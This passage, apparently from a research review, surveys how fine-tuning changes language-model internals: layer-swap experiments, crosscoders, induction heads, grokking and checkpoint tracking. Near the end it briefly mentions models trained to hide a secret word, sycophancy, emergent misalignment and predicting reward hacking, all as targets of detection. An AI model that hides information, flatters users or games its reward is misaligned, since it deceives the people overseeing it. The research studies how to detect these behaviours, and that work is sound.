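and the interaction C = Δ_tuned − Δ_base. If C is zero, the new late layers have the same effect whichever early layers come before them. If C is positive, they work better with the early layers from their own model.

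Suppose the early layers supply a signal of strength 1 in the base model and 2 in the tuned one, and the late layers multiply it by 1 in the base model and 3 in the tuned one. With the base early layers, switching to the tuned late layers raises the score from 1 to 3. With the tuned early layers, the same switch raises it from 2 to 6. The interaction is the difference between the two increases, 4 − 2 = 2, and neither half of the network contains the whole change.

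Zhou tested five released pairs with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and C was positive in all of them. OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B tuned on maths, behaved very differently.

| Tuned model | Effect of its late layers after base early layers | Effect after its own early layers | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five instruction-tuned models | +0.76 | +2.44 | +1.68 |
| OpenMath2, on maths prompts | +3.43 | +3.28 | −0.15 |

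The instruction-tuned models' late layers had about three times as much effect after their own early layers as after the base model's. They made the tuned model's token the most likely one in 51 per cent of cases, compared with 22 per cent after the base model's early layers. OpenMath2's late layers had a larger effect, but they worked just as well on input from a model with no maths tuning. The size of a late-layer effect is therefore a poor guide to whether the late layers can produce it without tuned early layers.

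The first position where two models disagree is unusually informative, and at randomly chosen later disagreements the interaction was only 56 per cent as large. Networks that mix layers from the two models are also artificial. A tuned layer might fail on a base model's hidden state merely because the two models encode the same information differently. To test one version of this possibility, Zhou rotated one model's hidden states to match the other's as closely as possible, and the average interaction barely changed.

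Zhou then ran a controlled experiment to see what in the training produces this dependence. Two LoRA fine-tunes of the same base model learned to give identical answers in four formats: plain text, JSON, XML and reversed text. One learned from prompts that named the format in ordinary English, and the other from prompts that used a made-up code for each format, such as "DAX". Both used 1,928 examples, and both followed at least 99.8 per cent of the requests on new problems.

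Training with codes made the late layers more dependent on their own early layers. C was 5.56 logits higher than in the ordinary-English version in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 logits higher in Llama-3.1-8B. The difference was positive for all three seeds of each model but varied widely, from 3.1 to 9.5 in Qwen. In two of the three Llama runs, C was still negative after training with codes.

Zhou also changed the comparison token during the analysis, after finding that the original method chose different tokens for the two versions. Scoring the correct token alone still gave increases of 2.15 and 4.13 logits, though the interval for Qwen barely excluded zero.

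The increase may be because the base model's early layers already recognise a request for JSON but have no learned association for "DAX". During tuning, the early layers have to learn to recognise the code before the late layers can act on it. Two models can therefore pass every behavioural test of a rule with identical answers, even if they divide the computation differently between their layers.

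Suppose a researcher puts the base model's late layers into the finished cookery model and the closing sentence disappears. The model therefore needs its new late layers to produce the sentence, but those layers may depend on earlier ones to mark the question as cookery. Putting the new late layers into the base model would help show whether the earlier layers had to change too. The sentence might well appear, because a base model probably recognises cookery already. If the rule instead applied only to questions containing a made-up password, the late layers would probably also need early layers trained on the password.

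### Why tuning the middle layers can work better

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* also found that the last layers changed most, but that training the middle layers gave better results. The study, by Zhao, Gong and colleagues, compared base and SFT versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

Zhao and colleagues measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks arrange the same inputs relative to one another and equals 1 when the arrangements match. Between the base and tuned versions of OLMo 2 32B, CKA stayed above 0.98 until around layer 56 of 64, then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. The average hidden state also moved much further in the last five layers than in earlier ones. They call the drop in CKA precipitous, although the two networks' arrangements are still very similar at 0.94.

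In the models they fine-tuned themselves, the weights also changed most near the output. In the 13B model, the change in the attention weights grew from about 0.05 in the early layers to over 0.10 in the last. They suggest that the training signal is strongest next to the output and weakens as it travels back through the network. Their measure excludes the MLPs, which are the components Zhou exchanged.

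They then divided each network into fifths and added LoRA weights only to chosen parts, keeping the number of trainable weights nearly constant. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Model | LoRA in every layer | Best choice of middle layers | Layers chosen, counted from the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 28% | 37.5% | Second fifth |
| OLMo 2 13B | 27% | 30% | Second to fourth fifths |
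| OLMo 2 32B | 29% | 32% | Second and third fifths |

Training only one end of the network gave worse results. The 13B model scored 22 per cent with LoRA in the first fifth of the network. A 1B model scored 13.5 per cent with LoRA in the last fifth, compared with 19 per cent when LoRA was applied everywhere.

The gain of nearly ten points in the 7B model is hard to dismiss as chance. The three-point gains are less convincing, because each score would have a standard error of about 1.4 points with 1,000 test questions, and the best of several layouts will score well partly by luck. The 13B model showed the same pattern on ToxiGen, a test of recognising toxic text. Its accuracy peaked at 47.7 per cent with training in the fifth of ten segments and fell to 38.2 per cent with training in the last.

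Zhao and colleagues also swapped blocks of layers between the base and SFT models. On MMLU, swapping the first or last fifth of the layers lowered the 13B model's accuracy by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, and swapping middle layers raised it by 0.3. These differences may well be noise. MMLU is also poorly suited to detecting the effects of instruction tuning, because it is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, which may be nearly the same in both models.

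There are several ways to reconcile large changes in late layers with better results from training the middle:

- The labels overlap. Zhou's late block starts about 60 per cent of the way through the network, while Zhao and colleagues count everything from 20 to 80 per cent as the middle.
- Differences in hidden states accumulate. If 30 layers each add a small change in the same direction, the last hidden state differs most, even though no layer changed more than any other.
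- Ordinary training may change the last layers most because they are the easiest to change, not because changes there help most. A new last layer can only use what earlier layers have already computed, whereas later layers can build on a change in the middle.

Zhou's results for instruction-tuned models fit the last of these explanations, because those models' late layers had a much larger effect when paired with their own early layers. OpenMath2 fits less well. If its late layers work on a base model's hidden state, training late layers alone should be a reasonable way to learn maths. The results don't directly contradict each other, since Zhou scored single tokens and swapped about 40 per cent of the network, while Zhao and colleagues scored whole solutions and trained only the last fifth. Applying both methods to one maths-tuned model would show whether the findings conflict.

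Zhao and colleagues go further and propose that forgetting happens mainly in the last layers, while the middle layers combine new knowledge with old. Their direct evidence is slight. On the prompts of one instruction-following test, perplexity was 14.54 after training the middle layers and 14.65 after training the last layers. Lower perplexity here means less forgetting.

Post-training also changes which layers of a model identify the task. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) located the attention heads that carry task information when the prompt gives instructions and when it gives worked examples. In base models, the heads for instructions were on average several layers deeper than those for examples. In post-trained models, the two sets were at almost the same depth. A tuned model may therefore identify what the user wants in earlier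 layers than its base model does, but choose the next word in later ones.

### Earlier studies and their interventions

Three studies from 2023 and 2024 shaped the view that fine-tuning mostly adjusts what is already in the network. They used very different evidence, and only two altered the network's internals.

Wu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, compared LLaMA with Vicuna, a version tuned on conversations. They used gradients to estimate how much removing each word of a prompt would affect each word of the response. Instruction words such as "Fix grammar errors" had a more sustained influence on Vicuna's responses than on LLaMA's. On one set of prompts, the average score for this influence was 1.56 in Vicuna and 1.27 in LLaMA. The score was also higher when Vicuna followed the instruction than when it didn't.

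Wu and colleagues also looked for pairs of related words in the weights of each attention head. Among heads in the first eight layers whose links to a verb had changed, 66 per cent had gained links if it was an instruction verb such as "write" or "classify", compared with 50 per cent if it was an ordinary verb. The full lists of word pairs changed more in higher layers, in line with the later results from Zhao and colleagues, although other researchers have cited the study as evidence that instruction tuning mainly changes lower layers. Wu and colleagues didn't disable or replace any heads, so they couldn't show that the new links cause a model to follow instructions.

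Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) present the evidence for the "wrapper" account in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They trained a small transformer to count letters in a string, mostly the letter *a*, and then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could succeed by counting *a* and adding one.

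After the model was fine-tuned on this shortcut at a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count *a* and damaged its ability to count *b*. Those neurons seem to have been a small addition to a counter that still worked. In a second test, Jain and colleagues trained the model to count *a* again. The model fine-tuned on the shortcut recovered the ability in about 3,000 steps, while a comparison model that had only ever learned to count *b* took 4,500.

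They found the same tendency in models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to avoid plot twists, then retrained them to include twists. With the larger of two learning rates, the share of stories with a twist rose within 30 steps from 12–44 per cent to 56–88 per cent, depending on the fine-tuning method. A model that had never seen twists in pretraining reached only 31 per cent in that time. But the old ability doesn't always survive so well. With a higher learning rate and no shortcut in the data, fine-tuning changed which letters a counting model attended to.

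In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) moved from toy tasks to Llama-7B. They gave the model sentences such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and asked what one of the boxes contained. They found a circuit of 72 attention heads by replacing activations along particular paths between components. The circuit still matched the whole model's accuracy of 66 per cent when they replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average.

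Prakash and colleagues then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions. In Vicuna, the heads scored 65 per cent, against 67 for the full model. In the two versions tuned on arithmetic, the heads scored 73 and 72 per cent, against 82 for both full models. To find the source of the improvement, they copied the outputs of one group of heads at a time from an arithmetic-tuned model into Llama-7B. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the object's name gave Llama-7B the tuned model's full accuracy.

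This strongly supports the reweighting account, because a base model can hardly use activations from a mechanism that works in a completely different way. But the circuits the researchers found in the arithmetic-tuned models had 175 heads, more than twice as many as the original. The additional heads seemed to do the same jobs as the old ones, so fine-tuning had apparently added them to an existing mechanism. The researchers left the question of when this happened to future work.

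### The search for newly built mechanisms

More recent studies have mostly found the same thing. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) identified attention heads that represent which task a prompt calls for. For most tasks, base models had fewer of these heads than their tuned versions, but the heads were largely the same ones and had a comparable effect on the output.

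*Rewired or Gated?*, the study of how tuned models treat false statements in a prompt, also directly tested reweighting against rewiring. To compare two sets of important heads, the researchers divided the number in both sets by the number in either. They decided in advance to count an overlap above 0.6 as high and one below 0.3 as low. The average overlap was 0.74 for Llama, 0.60 for Qwen and 0.82 for Gemma.

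The researchers also amplified or suppressed the heads they had identified. Reliance on the prompt moved in the predicted direction in all 36 tests, but the tests reused the same heads and models, so they were not independent. Suppressing five heads reduced the base Gemma model's reliance on the prompt by 83 percentage points, while suppressing random late heads had almost no effect.

The connections between components changed more than the heads did. The overlap in connections was 0.61 in Llama, 0.54 in Gemma and 0.39 in Qwen. Under the study's rules, changed connections could not count as rewiring if the same heads still mattered. That definition is reasonable, but it makes the new-mechanism account harder to support, since fine-tuning could create a new mechanism by connecting old parts differently. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* gives the account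 somewhat more support, because its arithmetic circuits kept most of their components while the connections changed.

*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) describes experiments on GPT-2-small, a 124-million-parameter model. Fine-tuning it to judge which of two numbers is greater mostly strengthened the circuit it already had. But when the researchers damaged a different circuit with corrupted training data and then reversed the damage, the repaired circuit included some new components.

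None of these studies found a complete mechanism that the base model lacked, but most were unlikely to find one because they used tasks that the base model could already do at least partly. It must therefore already have had some mechanism for them. Broad instruction following has the same problem, since Hewitt and colleagues found that base models already rank suitable answers above unrelated ones. A fair test needs a behaviour that the base model can't produce with any prompt that doesn't explain the rule.

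Zhou's made-up codes come closest to showing that fine-tuning builds a new mechanism. Because the codes were invented, fine-tuning must have added the link between "DAX" and its format. But the formats themselves weren't new to the base model, so fine-tuning may only have connected the code to a mechanism that was already there. Zhou didn't look for the components involved. A researcher could search for a feature that responds to the code only in the tuned model, perhaps with a crosscoder, which describes both models' activations with one shared set of features. If disabling that feature stopped the model from following the code but not from following the same request in plain English, fine-tuning would have built at least a small new mechanism.

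## Following internal mechanisms from checkpoint to checkpoint

Most studies that follow a mechanism as it forms concern pretraining or toy models, but several of their methods would also suit a fine-tuning run.

### The matching problem

Suppose the cookery researcher finds a feature at step 50 that separates questions about food from other questions, and trains a probe, a small classifier, to read that feature from the model's activations. In a two-dimensional example, the feature lies along (1, 0), so the probe measures how far the activations extend in that direction. By step 100, training has rotated the feature to (0, 1). The old probe now reads zero for every food question, although the model separates food questions from others as well as before.

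A feature found at one checkpoint therefore doesn't automatically correspond to a feature at the next. The simplest check is to train a new probe at each checkpoint. If the new probe works and the old one fails, the information is still there but its representation has changed. But a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information.

The network's own later layers can fail in the same way as the old probe. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, call this readout misalignment: a feature rotates or changes in strength, and the layers that read it don't adapt. Realigning those layers restores the ability. Later layers can't undo the damage, however, if the feature has faded or come to overlap with others. To measure how cleanly a layer represents feature *i*, Masip and colleagues use its allocated capacity

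C_i = (φ_i · φ_i)² / Σ_j (φ_i · φ_j)²

where φ_i is the feature's vector and the sum covers every feature in the layer. With two features at (1, 0) and (0, 1), each has a capacity of 1. If the second rotates to (0.6, 0.8), the capacity of both falls to 1 / 1.36, or about 0.74, because reading either one now picks up some of the other.

The distinction matters for the "wrapper" account of fine-tuning, which holds that old abilities survive underneath new behaviour. An ability lost through readout misalignment should return quickly with retraining, but one whose features have faded may have to form again.

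### How a crosscoder matches features

A sparse autoencoder describes a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. If researchers train a separate dictionary for each checkpoint, feature 812 in one has nothing to do with feature 812 in another. A crosscoder solves this by learning a single dictionary for several checkpoints at once. It takes the activations x_c that each checkpoint c produces for the same token and processes them in two steps:

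- **Encoding:** It multiplies each checkpoint's activations by that checkpoint's own encoder matrix, adds up the results with a bias, and sets negative values to zero. This gives one shared list of feature strengths, f.
- **Decoding:** Each checkpoint has its own decoder, which gives feature *i* a vector d_i,c in that checkpoint's activations. Adding up these vectors, each multiplied by its feature's strength, plus another bias gives the reconstruction x̂_c.

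Training minimises

Σ_c ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + Σ_c Σ_i f_i · ‖d_i,c‖

The squared terms penalise poor reconstruction. The rest is a sparsity penalty, which discourages the crosscoder from using many features or giving a feature a long decoder vector where it isn't needed.

In the cookery example, the rotated food feature could keep the same number at both checkpoints, with a decoder vector along (1, 0) at step 50 and (0, 1) at step 100. A feature that formed between those steps should have a decoder vector of near-zero length at step 50.

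### When a feature starts to matter

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders to study how billion-parameter versions of Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual model BLOOM learn grammar during pretraining. They chose checkpoints by looking for changes in accuracy on subject–verb agreement and in the similarity of middle-layer activations between checkpoints. Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50 per cent, which is chance, to over 90 per cent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. One of their crosscoders therefore compared checkpoints at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens.

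The length of a decoder vector shows how strongly a checkpoint represents a feature, but not whether the feature affects the model's answers. Bayazit and colleagues therefore estimated each feature's indirect effect. They started from

m = log p(wrong word) − log p(correct word)

and estimated how much m would rise if they set the feature to zero. Suppose the model gives "are" a probability of 0.6 and the wrong word "is" 0.1, so m is −1.79. If removing a feature changes these to 0.4 and 0.2, m becomes −0.69, and the indirect effect is 1.10. A positive value means that the feature was helping.

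The *relative* indirect effect is a feature's indirect effect at one checkpoint divided by the sum of its effects at all three checkpoints. A feature with effects of 0.04, 1.36 and 0.60 would score 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30. Those are the published scores for a Pythia feature that responds to plural nouns for people, one of five features in the table.

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
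|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Pythia relied more on features for particular tokens early in training, and more on features for grammatical classes later. This shift continued after 4 billion tokens, when accuracy had already levelled off, so a model can change a good deal internally while its measured behaviour stays flat. BLOOM replaced many features specific to one language with features that worked across several, especially languages written in the Latin alphabet.

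The relative score discards both the size and the sign of an effect, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another would look shared. The effects are also estimated from gradients, and people labelled the features. With only three checkpoints, the dates are very rough, and the preposition feature could have become important at any point in the last 282 billion tokens.

### Updating one dictionary along the run

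*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a more continuous method, SAE-Track. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the first checkpoint, uses that autoencoder as the starting point for the second checkpoint's, and so on. Because activations change little between neighbouring checkpoints, each later autoencoder needs less than a twentieth of the training the first one did. Each feature keeps its number from one checkpoint to the next, and researchers can run the method while the language model is still training.

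Xu and colleagues applied it to Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and to small GPT-2 models. Features for single tokens were present before training, while features for broader concepts formed later, and mostly gradually. To measure this, Xu and colleagues took the 25 texts that most activated a feature at the end of training. At each checkpoint, they calculated how much more similar the activations for those texts were to each other than to activations for random text.

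The features' directions kept drifting after their meanings had settled, and stabilised only late in training. A researcher who took a change in direction as evidence of a new function would therefore wrongly infer many new functions.

A crosscoder optimises one dictionary for a few checkpoints together, whereas SAE-Track can follow a long series but matches features only through inheritance. Some features keep their number but change meaning along the way, so the researcher still has to check what each one responds to. For the cookery run, SAE-Track seems better for finding roughly when a feature changes, and a crosscoder for comparing the checkpoints before and after the change.

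### Features that only look new

A crosscoder can make it look as though fine-tuning created a feature that the base model already had. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) traces this error to two effects of the sparsity penalty.

One error is called complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has strength 1 and its vector should have length 0.1 in the base model. In the loss above, shrinking that vector to zero raises the reconstruction error by 0.01 but lowers the penalty by 0.1. The crosscoder therefore drops the feature from the base model's decoder, and the feature seems to exist only in the tuned model.

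In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared concept into two features, one for each model. A shared feature of strength 1 with vectors of length 1 in both models has a penalty of 2. Two separate features, each with a vector of length 1 in one model and zero in the other, together have the same penalty, so the loss does not favor the shared version.

Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling to detect both problems. The method finds the multiple of a supposedly new feature that best fits the base model's activations, then divides it by the corresponding multiple for the tuned model. A ratio near zero means the feature is probably new, and a ratio near one means both models have it equally. On Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features that a standard crosscoder assigned only to the chat model failed the test.

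They also replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features active across a batch. This removes the direct pressure to shorten vectors and makes duplicates wasteful, since each duplicate takes up one of the limited places. With BatchTopK, most of the apparently new features passed.

Minder and colleagues then added features to the base model's activations and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They split the top-ranked BatchTopK features into two halves by how specific each feature seemed to the chat model. Over nine tokens near the start of each response, the more specific half closed 50 per cent of the gap to the chat model's predictions, and the other half closed 6 per cent. Over full responses, the whole dictionary closed only 59 per cent of the gap, so a crosscoder can miss much of what tuning changed.

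About 40 per cent of the chat-only features were active mainly on the chat template's markers. In the cookery study, a feature that first appears at step 20 might therefore represent the new format, even if the closing sentence appears at the same step. The researcher could check by looking for the feature in a second run that has the same template but no closing sentence.

With narrow fine-tuning, a crosscoder may have the opposite problem and miss features that really are new. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, explain that a rare change adds little to the reconstruction error, so shared features take up nearly all the active slots. They add a loss term that penalizes errors in reconstructing the *difference* between the two models' activations, and they let only features outside a designated shared group explain that difference. They also include text written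 by each model, which makes the differences easier to find.

Kassem and colleagues tested this crosscoder on ten narrowly tuned models, including some with emergent misalignment and one trained to hide a secret word. Adding or subtracting the features it found changed the trained behaviours. Earlier crosscoders did worse, but a simpler method that examines activation differences without a learned dictionary did about as well. These tests used finished models. Early checkpoints would usually differ even less from the base model, so new features would probably be harder to find.

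### Induction heads

The best-known mechanism that researchers have followed as it formed is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat". A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "sat" records that "cat" came before. When "cat" appears again, the induction head attends to positions that follow an earlier "cat" and copies the token there.

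Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, identified induction heads by testing attention heads on repeated sequences of random tokens. An induction head had to attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raise that token's logit. Olsson and colleagues also measured how much the model benefited from earlier text by subtracting its loss on the 50th token from its loss on the 500th.

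They tracked both measures through the training of 34 transformers. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed in a brief window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) reports that the benefit from earlier text was below 0.15 nats before this window and about 0.4 after it. The total training loss showed only a small bump.

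Two curves can rise together without one change causing the other. Disabling the heads in a finished model shows that the model depends on them at that checkpoint, but not that it gained the ability because they formed. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture by adding a "smeared key". In attention, a position's key is the information that helps determine whether later positions attend to it. The smeared key includes information about the previous token from the start of training, so the model no longer needs the earlier head to supply it.

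If induction heads cause the improvement, the smeared key should let it happen in one-layer models, which otherwise never show it. It did, and in deeper models the improvement came earlier. The smeared key might also help other mechanisms that use the previous token, so the result doesn't prove that induction heads account for all of the improvement. Olsson and colleagues describe their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, and mainly correlational for large models.

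Later experiments examined how induction heads form. Singh, Moskovitz and Hill (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, held chosen activations fixed throughout training on synthetic data and identified three smaller circuits that interact to make the heads appear suddenly. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that in a simplified transformer the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context would make the wait about four times as long. This is a rare case of theory predicting how the timing of a mechanism changes, but it depends on knowing the mechanism and using a very simple task.

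An attention head's function may change during training. Barez and colleagues describe induction heads that later come to represent the task, and algorithms that persist while the components implementing them change, so tracking one head across checkpoints is different from tracking one mechanism.

### Grokking and progress measures

In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but generalises to new ones only much later. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the possible pairs. The network soon got these pairs right, but its accuracy on the rest stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, then rose to nearly 100 per cent.

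By examining the finished network, they worked out its algorithm. It represents each number as a position on a circle and adds two numbers by combining their rotations. For numbers a and b, it scores each possible answer c using terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

Each such term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With k = 1 alone, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from 1. The network mainly used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these five terms are weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores about −2.

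Nanda and colleagues used their knowledge of the algorithm to define two progress measures, numbers computed from a model's internals that track a mechanism as it forms. Restricted loss is the loss when only those five frequencies are kept, and it falls as the circular algorithm becomes good enough to work by itself. Excluded loss is the loss when those five frequencies are removed, and it rises as the network relies more on the algorithm and less on memorised answers.

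The measures revealed three phases. The network first memorised the training pairs, then gradually built the circular algorithm. Finally, weight decay, a training rule that continually shrinks the weights, removed the memorised answers. Test accuracy jumped only in this last phase, after the algorithm had formed.

Barez and colleagues report similar delays in language models. In one case, attention patterns for syntax appeared before accuracy on a grammar test improved, and suppressing those patterns delayed the improvement. In another, circuits for recalling facts formed while factual performance was flat. They caution that nobody has shown that the quantitative results from grokking carry over to large-scale pretraining. The same caution applies to fine-tuning, because the cookery model trains on its data three times rather than 10,000 and starts from a pretrained network.

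A progress measure for the cookery rule could still work the same way. After finding the food feature in the finished model, a researcher could remove its counterpart at every checkpoint and measure how much the log-probability of "Check" falls after food answers. If this drop grows before the model starts producing the sentence, the mechanism was forming before the behaviour was visible.

### The local learning coefficient

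Unlike these progress measures, the local learning coefficient (LLC) doesn't require a detailed explanation of the finished mechanism. It measures how quickly the region of nearly optimal weights around a solution shrinks as the permitted loss approaches the minimum. If the permitted excess loss is ε, the region's volume is roughly proportional to ε^λ, where λ is the LLC.

In a model with a single weight w, whose best value is zero, suppose the excess loss can be at most ε. If the excess loss is w², the weight can lie anywhere between −√ε and √ε, so λ is 1/2. If the excess loss is w⁴, λ is 1/4. Reducing ε by a factor of 10,000 shrinks the permitted range by a factor of 100 in the first case but only 10 in the second. A low λ means many nearby weight settings work almost equally well, which the theory treats as a simpler solution.

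Barez and colleagues report that the LLC changes during training at about the same times as known structures form in transformers. Researchers can also calculate it for one attention head or on one kind of data. In a two-layer model, the heads' LLC curves gradually separated into groups that matched the heads' functions. By following these curves, researchers found a previously unknown circuit for common token sequences whose parts need not be next to each other. Unlike measures designed for induction heads, the LLC helped reveal this circuit without anyone having to specify it in advance.

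But estimating these narrower versions takes a lot of compute, and researchers have so far done it only in toy models. The LLC's definition also assumes that the model is at a local minimum of the loss, which a checkpoint from the middle of a run usually isn't. A change in the LLC is therefore best treated as a reason to look more closely, especially since another general measure, turns in the path of LoRA weights, didn't track misalignment in an earlier experiment.

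### Forked runs

Even when the curves for a feature and a behavior match perfectly, the behavior might not depend on the feature. In the cookery run, a food feature and the closing sentence might both appear at step 35 because that batch contained unusually clear examples.

Forked runs, which continue training from one checkpoint with a single factor changed, can test the connection. The branches share weights and history up to the fork, so if they then differ by more than repeated runs of the same branch do, the changed factor is the likely cause. The smeared key experiment also changes one factor, the architecture, but its altered models differ from the start of training.

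Suppose the researcher forks the cookery run at step 25. One branch continues normally, one suppresses the food feature during training, and one suppresses a random direction of similar strength, as a control, because any interference might slow learning. If the sentence appears late only in the branch without the food feature, the feature probably helps the model learn the rule. Each branch needs several seeds.

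Forking a run can also show when its outcome becomes settled. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers restarted training from different checkpoints with different random noise. Branches from early checkpoints could end in separate low-loss regions, while branches from later ones usually ended at points connected by a straight path of low loss. Researchers test for such a path by averaging the two sets of weights in various proportions and measuring the loss of each mixture. If both models have a loss of 0.2 but their midpoint has a loss of 1.5, there is a barrier between them.

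A barrier suggests that the two models work differently, but the lack of one doesn't guarantee that they work the same way. Fine-tuned branches start from the same pretrained weights and may have no barrier between them even if one learns the closing sentence as a general habit and the other learns it only for cookery, so the researcher would still have to test their behaviour.

### What researchers have applied to fine-tuning

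The most direct use of internal tracking during fine-tuning relies on persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits, such as sycophancy or a tendency to invent facts. Researchers can extract a persona vector automatically from a description of the trait. Barez and colleagues report that movement along the vector during fine-tuning correlates strongly with changes in the trait. They also report that projecting training examples onto the vector before fine-tuning can flag data likely to change the trait.

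Steering the model along the vector during fine-tuning also limits how far it acquires the trait. This is better evidence that the direction matters than the correlation alone, though steering may affect several features at once. Researchers must also name the trait in advance, so a vector for sycophancy is little use for detecting an unexpected habit, such as ending answers with a sentence about cooking times.

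A vector from the original model also has to keep its meaning as the weights change. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) studied LLaVA-More, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to answer questions about images. They took sparse autoencoders trained on the original language model and trained them further on LLaVA-More's activations. When they used only text tokens, the features' directions stayed close to the originals. Matching features between checkpoints may therefore be easier during fine-tuning than across most of pretraining, though a narrow rule could depend on one of the few features whose directions change.

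Naghashyar and colleagues call this method stage-wise diffing. They found that about 5 per cent of features had rotated substantially and were active on visual inputs. That share depends partly on their definition, which counted the quarter of features that rotated most as having rotated substantially. Removing one feature for "above" lowered accuracy on questions about that relation by 15.5 points and on general questions by 0.1. Removing random features from the same layer lowered accuracy by 0.9 points.

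The removal test is good evidence that the feature matters in the finished model. But the study compares only two models, so it can't show when the change happened. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) builds on the same two-model comparison and uses the features it finds to steer the model.

Masip and colleagues used crosscoders to follow features in an image model as it learned CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, in a series of tasks. Their theory predicts that a new task does little harm to old features it never activates, unless weight decay makes them fade. The theory predicts the most harm when a new task uses an old feature in a conflicting way. Teaching the cookery model to leave the sentence off tax answers might therefore disturb its existing features more than teaching it about an unrelated subject would. This suggestion extrapolates from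 a simplified model and an image network.

### Warnings found in hindsight

A weakness of nearly all these internal signals is that researchers found them after they knew what the model had learned. Nanda and colleagues needed the finished algorithm to define restricted loss. Xu and colleagues used the final checkpoint to choose the texts for their measure. Barez and colleagues raise the same objection to the LLC, whose changes researchers have matched to known events but not used to predict new ones.

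Warning signs found in hindsight look more reliable than they are. If a researcher calculates 100 internal measures after training, a few will probably have changed by chance shortly before the behaviour appeared. A study of only the runs where the behaviour appeared also can't show how often the signal gives a false alarm.

Researchers have made some progress on forecasting. Barez and colleagues describe methods that use smaller models or partly trained checkpoints to predict which sequences a model will memorise. Researchers can also fine-tune small models on varying amounts of data for a task and use the results to predict whether the ability will emerge in models trained with up to four times as much compute. In a study of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model based on training diagnostics predicted later reward hacking with an AUROC of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. Persona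 features can also predict whether a fine-tuned model will show emergent misalignment.

These results partly answer the objection by showing that some outcomes are predictable. But they mostly concern whether a known behaviour will appear, not the step at which a new mechanism will form. For the cookery rule, a fair test would choose a measure and a threshold using one run, then use them to predict in advance when compliance will pass 50 per cent in a second run. The researcher should also apply the measure to runs trained on the same answers without the closing sentence. If it crosses the threshold in those runs too, it is detecting fine-tuning in general rather than the rule.
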